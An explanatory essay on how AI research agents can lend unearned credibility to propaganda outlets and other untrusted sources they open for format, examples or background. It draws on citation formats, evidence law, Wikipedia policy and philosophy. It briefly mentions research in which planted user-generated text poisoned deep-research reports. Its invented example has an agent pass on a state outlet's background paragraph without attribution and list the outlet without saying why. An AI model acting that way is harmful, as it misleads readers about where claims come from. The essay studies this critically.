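# Credibility laundering by AI agents that use untrusted sources for format, examples or background

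## How a research agent finds, reads and cites its sources

Credibility laundering is an unearned rise in people's trust in a source, or in its content, because a trusted intermediary passed it on. The intermediary can be a newspaper, an encyclopedia, a search engine or a research agent, which is an AI system that plans searches, opens web pages and writes an answer or report from them. Sometimes a research agent copies the layout of a page from a propaganda outlet or an unreliable website, borrows an example from it or picks up some background, without relying on it as evidence. Such use might still raise trust in the source, shift what readers believe and change what the model writes. No published experiment appears to have tested this whole process, though many have tested a single step. Every step depends on what research agents do with the pages they open.

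OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer research agents, which companies usually sell under the name "deep research". Each combines a large language model, a program that generates text, with software that runs searches and fetches pages for it. These systems increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for research. A research agent repeats this loop many times, whereas an ordinary chatbot may search once and answer within seconds. Google's agent should finish most tasks within 20 minutes and has a limit of an hour, according to the company's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*.

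### The country brief

In an invented example, a user asks a research agent for a two-page brief on a country, laid out like a news agency's. The agent searches for country briefs and opens one from a state outlet, a news organisation that the country's government owns and directs. It copies the order of the sections: leadership, economy, security, foreign relations. It uses one headline as a style sample. It also copies a paragraph of background on the history of a border dispute, with light rewording. The growth figures, election dates and other facts come from elsewhere. The agent lists the state outlet's page among its sources, although it opened the page only for its layout.

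Nobody in this story lied or attacked anything. The user asked for a format and the agent went and found one.

### Planning and searching

The model starts with only the user's request and any standing instructions from the developer. It uses these to draft a plan, usually a set of smaller questions. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can review and edit the plan before the research begins. They can also restrict the agent to a list of websites. Google offers developers a similar review step, which is off by default. In the country-brief case, the plan might include a line such as "find model briefs for format". A user who read it would know that the agent planned to look for examples, but not which page it would pick.

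Next the model writes search queries. Google estimates about 80 queries for a typical task and up to about 160 for the larger version of its agent. A search normally returns a list of results, each with a title, a web address and a short extract from the page, called a snippet. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, treats fetching a page as a separate operation from searching.

Search snippets reach the model before it has opened any page. With the basic version of the search tool for the Claude models, every search result reaches the model, relevant or not, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. Newer versions let the model write code that filters the results first. Some agents read only snippets. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested agents with snippets alone and with full pages, and planted text changed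 some reports in both settings. So the state outlet's headline can reach the model even if the agent decides not to open the page, and the reader of the finished brief would normally have no sign of that.

### Opening pages and keeping notes

OpenAI lets its reasoning models search the web, open a page, and find text within a page. Opening a page typically adds much more of it to the model's context, which is all the text the model can read as it writes, than a search snippet does. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the context to working memory and contrasts it with the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Normally, the user's messages, the model's replies and its search results accumulate in the context in order, and earlier turns stay there in full.

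Google estimates that a typical research task uses about 250,000 input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and that the larger version uses up to about 900,000. It estimates that 50 to 70% of these come from a cache, which means that the model processed the same text at an earlier step. The agent therefore reads less distinct text than the totals suggest. If it opens a page early on, the model may receive that page again at many later steps.

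Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, put the process into symbols. Before step *t* the agent holds a research state $s_{t-1}$, made up of its plan, the evidence so far and any intermediate work. It chooses an action $a_t$ (plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise), the action yields an output $o_t$, and the agent updates its state:

$$s_t = U(s_{t-1}, a_t, o_t)$$

After the last step *T* it generates the report from the final state, $r = G(s_T)$.

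On this account, the report depends only on the final state, so a page can influence the report only through what the update *U* has kept of it. But *U* can keep a page's wording and lose the reason the agent opened the page.

Agents differ in how much earlier material they keep. Of the two open systems that Zhu and colleagues compared, DeerFlow preserves the documents it retrieves and passes them to the component that writes the report. WebThinker first compresses them into a memory, then drafts and edits section by section. A third design appears in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), a platform on which people judge agents' reports. The model is instructed to summarise the earlier turns and keep what it considers important, and later turns receive this summary as their history. The instructions list the plan, drafts, queries and search results as things to carry forward, but not the reason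 for opening a page.

In the country brief, the state outlet's paragraph could lose its attribution at this stage. Suppose the agent's notes contain a sentence from it on how the border dispute began. If the notes leave out who published the sentence, or that the agent wanted only the page's layout, the model has nothing to distinguish it from a historian's sentence when it writes the brief. This is an inference from the designs, and neither Zhu and colleagues nor *Deep Research Comparator* measured how often it happens. Compression can also prevent the problem by discarding the paragraph altogether.

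ChatGPT shows the user the agent's progress while it works and an activity history beside the finished report. Google's agent can stream summaries of its intermediate reasoning, but by default it sends none. The person who asked for the brief may therefore be able to trace the visit to the state outlet. A colleague who receives the brief as a PDF will probably have only the text and its references.

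### Writing from everything in the context

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the context *C* and the tokens it has already written:

$$P(x_i \mid C, x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

This is the sense in which a model "conditions on" its context. Pages need not have an equal effect, or even a noticeable one, and a model can give most of its context almost no weight. But the formula doesn't divide *C* into pages that may affect the claims and pages that may affect only the layout. The state outlet's section order, choice of words and version of the border dispute all entered *C* together.

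A developer or user can add an instruction to use the page for format only. The instruction adds text to *C* that makes some continuations likelier and others less likely. It may work well, but the outlet's assertions remain in *C*. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context fills, so a model with dozens of pages in its context may not always keep track of why it opened each one.

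### Attaching citations

The last step produces the citations the reader sees, each of which ties a passage of the answer to a web page. In the companies' formats for developers, OpenAI's citation object contains the address, title and location of the cited source. Google's format links a stretch of the answer, marked by its start and end positions, to an address. Anthropic's includes the address, the title, an index code and up to 150 characters of the cited text.

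None of these has a field for why the agent opened the page or what it used from the page. Anthropic's extract comes closest, because a reader can compare the quoted words with the claim. But an extract from the state outlet's "background" would have the same form as one from a national statistics office.

A consulted source is a page the agent opened, and a cited source is a page it shows to the reader as a reference. An agent can open a page and never mention it, or cite a page after reading only the snippet. Companies use these terms less precisely. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a "sources" list as every address the model "consulted", but also as every address retrieved in a search, which would include pages the agent never opened. This list is often longer than the list of citations. Reports in ChatGPT have a section headed "sources used", but its help page does not specify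 what counts as use.

In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the pages that search-enabled models visited with the pages they cited, using about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. OpenAI's models seemed to cite nearly everything they visited, but Strauss and colleagues attributed this to OpenAI trimming its logs. A "visit" in their data means an entry in the search log, not necessarily an opened page. The rates are also historical, since newer models have replaced the ones they studied.

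The problem with the logs persists in newer systems. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined what four public answer services exposed in July 2026. In the responses from Gemini and Perplexity, every exposed candidate source was also credited, so there was no record of pages considered and left out. In ChatGPT's responses, only 5 of the 604 credited addresses appeared among the 1,481 in the exposed search results. The study interprets the visible sources as an attribution produced along with the answer. It covered quick answer services, not research agents, but if the same holds for research agents, an outsider cannot tell from the displayed list which pages were in the context.

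A report can also list a page that no sentence cites. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search engines and research agents, found that systems listing many links often leave them uncited in the text, "creating a false impression of validation". The country brief lists the state outlet this way, so a reader can't tell whether the outlet supplied a growth figure or an arrangement of headings.

Asking agents to cite more will not fix credibility laundering. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models that were told to cite any sources they consulted, and they gave at least one link in 85 to 98% of responses. The models that cited more often were not reliably more accurate (rank correlation 0.31, p = 0.54), though six models are too few to rule out a relationship. An agent that followed the instruction to cite every source consulted would cite a state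 outlet even if it had used it only for layout.

### Untrusted sources

An untrusted source is one whose assertions should not by themselves raise anyone's belief in them. Its content may still be true, and a state outlet will usually get the football scores right. There are several kinds:

- A propaganda outlet publishes news and comment in the service of a government, party or movement, often mixing accurate reports with slanted or false ones.
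- A content farm turns out cheap articles in bulk to catch search traffic and advertising money.
- An impostor site copies the name, design or web address of a real newspaper or institution so as to pass for it.
- An unvetted user post is a comment, thread, video or wiki edit that nobody responsible for its accuracy checked before it went up.

Research agents often retrieve user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions to three open research agents, and 17 to 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved were on platforms for user-generated content. Such platforms accounted for 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. The count includes Wikipedia, where volunteers check much of the content, so the unvetted share must be lower. The questions covered topics such as investments, antivirus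 software and restaurants, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an agent writing about politics would retrieve pages from a state media outlet.

Google advises developers to verify a report's sources by reviewing its citations. This is sensible, but it cannot reveal a page that shaped the text without being cited. If the agent does cite such a page, a reader who follows the advice will go to the state outlet.

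### What the country brief puts at stake

Non-evidential use means using a page for its format, an example or background, but not as evidence for any claim. The country brief raises three questions about this kind of use. The first is whether it affects readers' trust in the outlet. Readers who see the outlet listed beside a statistics office and an international news agency may conclude that the agent judged it fit to be there. The second is whether it affects readers' beliefs about the country, since everyone who reads the brief sees the paragraph on the border dispute, even if they never look at the sources. The third is whether it affects the rest of the model's text. The outlet's page was in the context while the model wrote about the economy and foreign relations, and may have influenced those sections too.

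The answers could easily differ. Deleting the outlet from the source list would stop it from gaining credibility by being listed, but would leave the borrowed paragraph in place, now with no indication of where it came from.

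## Using a source as evidence and using it for something else

An agent makes evidential use of a source when it offers the fact that the source makes a claim as a reason to believe that claim. It does this if it writes in a brief that "the economy grew by 4% last year, according to the state outlet", or if it states the figure as fact and links to the outlet.

The strength of that reason depends on how much likelier the source would be to say *p* if *p* were true than if it were false. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

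$$LR = \frac{P(\text{source says } p \mid p)}{P(\text{source says } p \mid \text{not } p)}$$

By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply their prior odds on *p* by this ratio. Suppose the outlet has a 0.95 probability of announcing that growth beat the forecast if it did, and a 0.90 probability if it didn't. The ratio is about 1.06, so a reader who started at 50% should move to about 51%. For a statistics office with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the ratio is 18, and the same reader should move to about 95%.

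The ratio depends on both the source and the claim. The state outlet might report a military defeat 20% of the time when one has happened and 1% of the time when none has. Its ratio for defeats would then be 20, higher than the statistics office's ratio for growth. An outlet is untrusted on subjects where its ratio is close to one, which are usually the subjects its owner cares about.

The ratio, high or low, doesn't determine how an agent has used a page. An agent that cites the outlet to support a claim about growth is using it as evidence, even if that evidence is nearly worthless. Copying the statistics office's headings doesn't use the office as evidence, although it would have been a strong source for the same claim.

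### Five other roles

An agent can also use a page for its format, as an example, as background, as a search lead or as an object of study. In the country brief, the state outlet's page served the first three purposes.

An agent that uses a page for format can borrow the order of its headings, the length of its paragraphs and the placement of its tables. One rough check is whether the borrowed part would suit a brief about any other country. The heading "Economy" would, but "Achievements of the government" might not, because it implies that the government had some.

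An agent may use one of the outlet's headlines as an example of headline style and copy its length, tense and syntax. It may also quote the headline, for instance to show how the outlet writes about protesters, if the answer attributes the words to the outlet. In either case, the agent must not adopt the headline's claim as its own.

An agent reads background on a subject to get a general idea of who the parties are, what they disagree about and which words each side prefers. This may help the agent ask better questions, but any statement of fact in its answer needs support from another source, which the agent uses as evidence. The paragraph on the border dispute had no such support.

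A search lead is a name, date, document title or link that takes the agent to a different source, and the agent may use only what it finds there as evidence. Wikipedia's verifiability policy has editors treat Wikipedia articles this way. They may not cite an article as a source, but they may cite its references directly after confirming that these support the content. A lead can still skew an answer by steering the search. If an untrusted outlet names one historian, the agent might read only that historian.

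Finally, the source can be the object of study. A state outlet's own page is excellent evidence that the outlet blamed a neighbouring country for shelling, but it gives little or no support to the claim that the neighbour fired the shells. The agent's answer may therefore repeat the accusation only as something the outlet said.

### What a statement may prove in court

In US evidence law, whether a statement is hearsay depends on what a party wants to prove with it. Rule 801(c), in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". Courts may not admit hearsay unless an exception applies. The same words offered for another purpose are not hearsay.

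The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) describes a clear case, *Tennessee v. Street* (1985), of using a statement for a purpose other than proving that it is true. Street, on trial for murder, claimed that the sheriff had read an accomplice's confession aloud and forced him to repeat it. The prosecution presented the accomplice's confession to the jury to show how much the two confessions differed. The differences counted against Street's story whether or not the accomplice had told the truth.

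When evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, Rule 105 requires the judge, if a party asks in time, to limit the evidence to its permitted purpose and instruct the jury to do the same. Under Rule 403, the judge can also exclude the evidence entirely if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. The commentary in the North Dakota Courts' *Rule 105* (2014), which covers a state rule with the same wording, calls total exclusion "a harsh remedy" for evidence that has some value. For a research agent, the milder remedy would be an instruction to use the state outlet only for layout, and the harsher one would be a block on its website.

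Several other rules deal with material that helps people without serving as evidence. Rule 107, in force since December 2024, covers illustrative aids, which help a jury understand the evidence or argument. Such an aid "is not evidence", and the jury normally can't have it during deliberations, but it must go into the record when practicable. Under Rule 612, if a witness refreshes their memory from a document while testifying, the opposing party may inspect the document, question the witness about it and introduce the relevant parts. Under Rule 404(b), a prosecutor who wants to mention a defendant's other crimes for a permitted purpose, such as showing motive, must give notice of the purpose and the reasoning behind it.

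All three rules give the other side some way to check. But the reader of a country brief has no opposing lawyer, and often has no record of what the agent read.

### What Wikipedia editors may take from a deprecated source

Wikipedia's editors apply a similar distinction to websites. They "deprecate" a source when a community discussion finds that it fails the site's reliability guideline in nearly all circumstances. The *Daily Mail* was the first, in 2017, and RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets, followed in 2020. According to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources, editors generally may not cite such a source as a reference, but they can normally cite it when the source itself is under discussion, for instance to describe its own viewpoint. The same page permits editors to use Telesur, a state-owned network, for the viewpoint of the Venezuelan government, with attribution.

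Wikipedia's verifiability policy sets five conditions for using a questionable source on itself:

- The material is neither unduly self-serving nor an exceptional claim.
- It makes no claims about third parties.
- It makes no claims about events not directly related to the source.
- There is no reasonable doubt that it is authentic.
- The article does not rest primarily on such sources.

The state outlet's claim about when it was founded would probably meet these conditions. Its claim to be the nation's most trusted broadcaster would fail the first, and its account of what the neighbouring country did in the border dispute would fail the second. Some editors want a narrower exception. Wikipedia's essay *Avoid self-descriptions*, which is not policy, argues that a self-description belongs in an article only if reliable independent sources give it weight.

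Editors also may not use a deprecated source to determine notability, Wikipedia's standard for whether a subject should have an article. Coverage by such a source doesn't count as a sign that a subject matters, even if every fact in it is correct. This usefully adds to the rule on hearsay, because an agent can adopt a source's emphasis without repeating any of its claims.

These rules apply to what editors put into articles. An editor may read RT for background and then write from better sources. Doing the same is riskier for a research agent, because RT's pages may still be in its context when it writes.

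### The deletion and substitution tests

An auditor who can rerun an agent could use the deletion test to find out what a page contributed. The auditor removes the page, runs the agent again and checks whether any claim, emphasis or wording changes. If the agent used the page only for format, the layout may change but the rest should not.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs will differ even with identical pages. The auditor needs several runs with the page and several without, and should discount any difference between the two groups that is no larger than the differences within each group. The page also has to be removed before the agent takes notes on it, because the notes may keep some of its sentences. Holding all the other pages fixed isolates the page's effect on the writing, while letting the agent search again also captures the page's effect on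 which other sources the agent finds.

A null result can be misleading. For example, if two state outlets carry the same paragraph, deleting one page may change nothing because the other still supplies the paragraph.

In the substitution test, the auditor replaces the untrusted outlet's page with a trustworthy one in the same format, such as a news agency's country brief with similar headings. If the claims, emphasis and wording of the agent's output stay the same, anything the agent took from the outlet's page could also have come from the news agency's. If they change, the difference may come from the content of either page. To help separate the two, the auditor can also test a version of the outlet's page that keeps the layout but replaces the text with neutral filler.

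An agent that finds a good substitute also has something better to use. Wikipedia's editors do this with the *Global Times*, a tabloid owned by the Chinese Communist Party. Its website may host announcements from government agencies, and Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources advises authors to find other pages with the same content.

Nobody appears to have published results from either test on a case like the country brief, so the results here are predictions. Removing the outlet's page would probably change the section order, but the news agency's page would supply a usable one. The headline passes if the brief's new headline shares only its length and syntax, and fails if the new headline also copies a verb like "thwarts". The border paragraph fails both tests. Without the outlet's page, it would disappear or its content would change, and with the agency's page instead, the brief would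 probably contain the agency's account of how the dispute began.

### A quotation, a timeline, a map and a loaded term

Suppose the user asks how officials talk about the dispute, and the agent quotes a minister's speech from the state outlet as an example of rhetoric. The quotation is the example, so it is acceptable that deleting the page would remove it. But the answer also claims that the minister said these words, and it relies on the outlet for that. Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources tells editors to avoid quotations and images from such sources because they can be manipulated or fabricated. If the ministry's own transcript or a full recording has the same words, the agent can cite that instead. The problem doesn't arise when the agent quotes the outlet's own editorial, because the page is then the original source.

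A "neutral" timeline is a harder case because every entry in it may be true. The outlet's timeline might begin in March, when the neighbouring country shelled a village, and leave out the February raid that provoked the shelling. An agent could confirm each date with a reliable source and still pass on the outlet's account of who started the conflict. The substitution test should catch this if the auditor compares which events appear and where the story begins. Rule 106 gives courts a partial remedy. When one party introduces part of a statement, the other can require the introduction of any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness should be considered with it.

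A border on a map is a claim about territory, even when the user wants only the map's colours and legend. If the agent redraws the map and keeps the outlet's solid line through the disputed province, it takes the outlet's side, even if the text never mentions the border. A substitute map might show that stretch as a broken line. But there may be no source that every party would accept as neutral, so the honest course is to say whose line the map follows.

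An agent that copies a source's template may also copy its loaded terms. If the outlet's brief has the heading "Reunification with the east", the agent may reuse it as part of the format, but the heading is also a claim that the east and the rest of the country belong together. If the agent had used a news agency's page instead, the heading might have been "Status of the eastern province". An auditor who compared only figures and dates would overlook this small difference in wording.

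### Why background is the least stable role

The word "reunification" carries a presupposition, a claim it takes for granted without asserting. Background is full of such words because it covers what everyone supposedly knows already. Suppose the border paragraph reads, "The dispute dates from 1974, when the army recovered the eastern province." The sentence asserts a date but presupposes that the province had been the country's before. A fact-checker can confirm 1974 without checking "recovered". Even a denial, "the army did not recover the province in 1974", tends to keep the presupposition.

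Hearsay rules differ on whether they cover implied content. The federal rule covers what a person intended as an assertion. The version in Open Casebook's *801* also covers anything a statement implies, if the statement's value as evidence comes from the speaker's belief in what it implies. A rule like the second suits research agents better, because the harm from a background paragraph often comes from what it implies.

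The reader of the brief gets the paragraph near the start, in the brief's own voice, and uses it to make sense of what follows. Format can stay format throughout, because a list of headings needn't be true to be useful. Background is useful to this reader only if it is true. (Researchers have also measured how background facts bias what models write.)

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly about expert witnesses. In *Smith v. Arizona*, a state laboratory analyst named Elizabeth Rast had tested suspected drugs but left the laboratory before the trial. The prosecution called another analyst, Greggory Longoni, who had not taken part in the testing. He went through Rast's notes for the jury and gave his "independent opinion" that the items were marijuana, methamphetamine and cannabis. The Arizona courts allowed this, reasoning that Rast's statements were used only to show the basis of Longoni's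 opinion, not to prove that they were true.

The Supreme Court rejected that argument and refused to take the state's "nonhearsay label at face value". It held that if an expert conveys a statement in support of an opinion, and the statement supports the opinion only if it is true, then the prosecution has offered the statement for its truth. Longoni's opinion depended on Rast's statements in this way, because it would have been worthless if she had lied about her tests.

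Seven of the nine justices joined this part of the opinion. Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed with the outcome but argued that the federal rule on expert testimony admits such statements only to help the jury evaluate the expert's opinion. The decision concerns a criminal defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses and does not interpret Rule 801, but its reasoning about sources fits the country brief well. An agent that logs the outlet's page as "background only" has still used it as evidence if the brief's section on foreign relations makes sense only when the border paragraph is true.

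Courts accept some facts without proof, a practice called judicial notice. Under Rule 201, the fact must not be subject to reasonable dispute, either because it is generally known in the area or because sources "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned" can readily settle it. The parties have a right to be heard on whether the court should take notice. A claim about the origin of a border dispute, supported only by one side's state outlet, would fall far short of this standard.

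### The objection that every use is partly evidential

A sceptic can object that a source never plays only one of these roles. A page that the agent opened for layout may also influence which facts it chooses, because the headings reflect somebody's view of what matters about a country. Choosing the outlet's page as a model also suggests that its authors know how to write a country brief, which gives them a little credibility.

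All of this is true, but a use can be non-evidential and still affect belief. The distinction concerns what the agent offers the reader as a reason to believe something. The jurors in Street's trial heard the accomplice's detailed account of a murder, and some of them may have believed it. But the prosecution offered that confession only for comparison, and its argument would have held even if the accomplice had been shown to be lying. The same test applies to the country brief. If somebody showed that everything on the outlet's page was false, the section order would be just as good, but the agent would have to remove the border paragraph.

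This reply makes the distinction usable, but the distinction then doesn't cover all of the source's influence. Suppose the agent takes only the headings from the outlet, drops the border paragraph and cites reliable sources for every fact. After reading the outlet's page, though, it calls the neighbouring government a "regime" throughout. No sentence in the brief relies on the outlet as evidence, and the note "used for format only" would correctly describe what the agent offered the reader. The deletion test could still show that the page had changed the text.

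## What credibility laundering is, and the argument that a citation confers credibility

Even if the agent drops the border paragraph and the word "regime" from the country brief and keeps only the state outlet's section order, a reader who had never heard of the outlet may think a little better of it after seeing it in the list of sources. If the outlet later reports that the neighbouring country is moving troops to the border, this reader may be more willing to believe it.

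This is credibility laundering if the extra trust is unearned and comes from the agent having passed the source on. Trust is unearned if it would disappear once the reader learned why the agent passed the source on. In this case, the reader would learn that the agent chose the source for the order of its headings, which has no bearing on whether its claims about troop movements are accurate.

By this test, even a reliable source can receive unearned trust. An agent that lists an excellent local newspaper only for its layout gives readers a bad reason to trust the newspaper, even though it is reliable. This can happen without anyone intending it.

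A source and its content can gain trust separately. Readers may believe a paragraph taken from an outlet that the brief never names, and an outlet may gain trust from being listed even if the brief repeats none of its claims.

### Neighbouring terms

In 2012 the communication scholar Adam Klein proposed a theory of information laundering to explain how white supremacist groups made their ideas look respectable online. *Fake News, Conspiracy Theories, and Lies* (Korta, 2018) describes the theory in detail. Material from openly racist websites passes through search engines, news and research sites, political blogs and social networks until it looks like legitimate information. Klein's examples include Holocaust denial and the false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States.

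Korta's version of the theory borrows its stages from money laundering. In placement, a propagandist prepares a misleading story and puts it online. In layering, the story spreads widely from site to site until people can no longer see its original source or motive. In integration, it becomes part of ordinary public discussion.

In information laundering, the claim spreads but readers no longer see its source. In the country brief, the outlet's name stays visible and gains trust, even if the brief repeats none of the outlet's claims. Information laundering also starts with someone who wants to spread a message, although the intermediaries may not know this. Klein, in *Hate Speech in the Information Age*, says search engines, political blogs and social networks play their part "unwittingly". Both kinds of laundering would occur if the outlet wrote its border paragraph to influence foreign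 readers and the agent copied it without a citation.

Language models sometimes cite works that don't exist. A check for these fabricated citations wouldn't flag the state outlet's page, because the page exists, the link works and the agent opened it.

Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, uses the term "confidence laundering" for weak analysis that looks rigorous because of its format. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a health programme cut costs. A table of average costs before and after the programme looks merely descriptive. The analyst could instead ask an AI system for a difference-in-differences analysis, which estimates a programme's effect by comparing changes in two groups. The system would produce p-values, confidence intervals, a chart and a confident paragraph of interpretation from the same data. A board would find this more convincing than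 the table, even if the data didn't meet the method's assumptions. Like credibility laundering, this can happen without anyone intending it, and Ashton notes that the analyst typically believes the method is sound. But the unearned trust in confidence laundering comes from how the analysis looks, whereas in the country brief it comes from the agent's choice of a source.

Ashton also describes a case closer to the country brief. Industry reports repeat that language models are 34% more likely to use words such as "definitely" when they are wrong, and attribute the figure to "MIT research". Ashton traced the citations to a website that gave no source for it.

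In *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, Bailey (2025) argues that many people treat fluent writing as a sign of truth, especially when an AI answer appears inside a search engine, email program or document editor they already trust. In trustwashing, the answer gains trust from its surroundings. Credibility laundering happens when a source gains trust from the answer, so trustwashing could increase the trust that the state outlet gains. Bailey recommends that AI systems show their sources by default so that users can trace each claim. This would help a reader check a growth figure, but it would also put the outlet's name in front of more people.

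### Levy's argument about invitations

The idea that a citation gives a source credibility has a close parallel in the debate about no-platforming, which is refusing people a chance to speak at a venue, such as a university, because of their views. In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that defenders of open debate concentrate on first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether a claim is true, and overlook higher-order evidence, which is about how people formed their beliefs. For example, if two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill and one gets £34 while the other gets £36, each should become less confident in their answer. Both have all the prices in front of them, but at least one of them has made a mistake.

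Levy argues that an invitation to speak at a university is also higher-order evidence. It suggests that the speaker is competent and sincere, and that their opinion deserves a respectful hearing. If the speaker's view is false, this evidence is misleading, and the university has some reason not to create it.

A similar argument about research agents has four premises:

1. When a trusted selector picks a source, its choice is evidence that the source is credible.
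2. Readers treat a research agent as a trusted selector.
3. A citation doesn't show why the agent picked the page.
4. An agent that picks a page for its format hasn't picked it for its reliability.

If all four are true, readers who see the state outlet in the list will tend to trust it more than they would if they knew why it was there. They can make this mistake even when they reason well. Levy (2019), in *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming*, calls the evidence from a platform "genuine" even when it misleads, and a person who responds sensibly to misleading evidence will still reach the wrong conclusion. So advice to think critically would help little unless it led readers to find out why the agent chose the page.

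### How much a selection proves

According to Levy, how much credibility an invitation confers depends on the venue's prestige and on how people think it chooses its speakers. Someone who climbs on a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner gains none, because he selected himself. Levy thinks *Root Cause* (2019), a documentary that claims root-canal treatment causes cancer, gained a little credibility from being on Netflix and Amazon, which are not very selective, but much less than a university invitation would confer. It would have gained none from YouTube, where people upload their own videos.

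Veber (2021), in *The Epistemology of No Platforming*, accepts that universities normally give their speakers some credibility but thinks that Levy overestimates how much. In 2002, as a prank, a student group at MIT invited Gene Ray to defend his theory of everything, the Time Cube. More often, organisers choose an athlete or a political pundit over a respected scholar because they want to fill the room. Veber concludes that an invitation is a weak and ambiguous signal.

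This is a good reason to give invitations less weight, but it supports the rest of the argument about citations. If selectors often have reasons unrelated to credibility, an audience that doesn't know this will give the chosen speakers too much credit. Levy similarly concedes that an invitation becomes much weaker evidence if the audience discovers that the speaker made a big donation or is the dean's cousin. The same is true of a citation if the reader discovers that the agent wanted the outlet's headings.

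Veber also disputes what an invitation conveys. Levy writes in the journal article that a platform is evidence that a view is "worth taking seriously". But a flat-earther's arguments can be worth hearing because people learn by working out where they fail, and in that sense the invitation isn't misleading. The state outlet's page was likewise worth opening for its usable layout, and a reader who sees it in the list of sources is mistaken only if they conclude that the outlet is also worth believing.

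Sophie Horowitz raised another objection in the comments on *Epistemology and Free Speech*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. She asked how opponents of an invitation can be so sure that the speaker is wrong. If an invitation is real evidence, she argued, it should make them less sure too. If they have independent grounds for doubt, such as poor credentials, then those grounds, rather than the speaker's conclusion, are the reason to refuse. Levy answered that people can be rightly confident that a well-qualified person is mistaken, citing the physicist Freeman Dyson on climate change. Horowitz still agreed that an invitation can mislead outsiders into thinking that the speaker's view is representative of the field.

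The argument about citations can avoid most of this dispute because it requires only that the agent had another reason for choosing the page, not that anybody knows the outlet's claims are false. A good log of the agent's work could show that reason.

### Whether readers see the agent as a selector

An AI agent's choice of a source may be weak evidence that the source is credible. A search engine finds pages partly because they match the query. If the agent then lists nearly everything it opened, its list is more like Amazon's catalogue than a university's programme of speakers, and a well-informed reader should give a source little credit for being on it.

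But the reader's trust depends on how they think the agent selects its sources. A reader who thinks the agent vetted every page will trust the outlet more, even if the agent was careless. Poor selection then makes the problem worse, because the reader gives the same credit to less deserving sources. The length of the list may matter too, since a list of eight sources looks more carefully selected than a list of eighty, although both agents might have opened the outlet's page for the same reason.

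Levy's argument cannot establish how readers see research agents, which is a question for experiments on citations and trust. If readers ignore the source list, or treat it as a record of everything the agent opened, the outlet will gain little or nothing from being listed.

### What the surrounding text can show

The citation formats have no field for the agent's purpose, but the sentence around a citation may reveal it. *Epistemology and Free Speech*, the post Horowitz commented on, distinguishes several ways a university can treat objectionable ideas. The university can endorse them, include a speaker who holds them without itself endorsing anything, acknowledge them by discussing them critically or with indifference, or ignore them.

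An agent can make similar choices. If it writes that "the state outlet, which the government owns, blamed the neighbouring country but offered no evidence", it reports the outlet's claim without endorsing it. The reader sees the outlet's name alongside a reason for caution, so the third premise is false for this citation, though it is true for a bare entry in a list.

Levy and Veber disagree about how easily a host can take back the credibility that an invitation gives a speaker. Levy thinks neither an opposing speaker nor a devastating reply from the audience can do it, because they answer the speaker's arguments but don't change the fact that the speaker was invited. By the same reasoning, an agent that cites an untrusted outlet can't take back the credibility the citation gives by listing a better source beside it. The better source might even make the outlet look more respectable.

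Veber replies that an invitation only implies that the speaker is credible, and that the host can easily cancel this implication by publicly explaining why it invited the speaker. Sometimes the host doesn't have to do anything. For example, anyone who looks up Ray's Time Cube will stop taking him seriously.

The two sides are closer on the first point than they seem. Levy accepts that learning about a donation or a family tie weakens the evidence an invitation provides, and a host that explains its motives gives the audience the same kind of information. In the country brief, the agent could add a short note that it used the page only for its section order. Relying on readers to check sources themselves is less promising here. Ray's audience had one strange name to look up, while the reader of a brief may have dozens, and a state outlet's website can look respectable. How well notes about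 a source's role work on real readers is an empirical question. The *Daily Nous* post takes the same view of whether a university's disavowal cancels the effect of its invitation.

### Whether a good layout is a sign of good reporting

The fourth premise could fail if well-organised pages tend to come from reliable publishers. A clear country brief takes some skill and money to produce, and a newsroom that edits carefully for structure may also check its facts carefully. In that case, a page the agent chose for its format would be slightly more likely than average to be reliable, and a small rise in trust would be reasonable.

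This is plausible when the alternatives are amateur websites, but much less so for the sources that matter most here, whose professional appearance is no evidence of honest reporting. A government can afford good designers for its state outlet, and an impostor site copies the layout of a real newspaper because readers associate that layout with reliability.

The premise also fails if the agent screens every page for reliability before using it for any purpose. Suppose a company lets its agent open only websites that its librarians have approved. Every citation, even one for format, then shows that a site passed the librarians' check. Some extra trust in the site would be earned, because a reader who learned that the agent used it only for format would still have a reason to trust it.

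### The costs of leaving the source out

Levy proposes that the remedy is sometimes to refuse the speaker a platform. A research agent could do something similar by refusing to open the state outlet's page, or by using the page without listing it as a source.

The second is also misleading, because a reader who sees only the statistics office and the news agency cited will assume that the brief came from them. Even if the agent took only the headings from the outlet, someone who later finds the outlet in the agent's log may wonder what else the agent left out.

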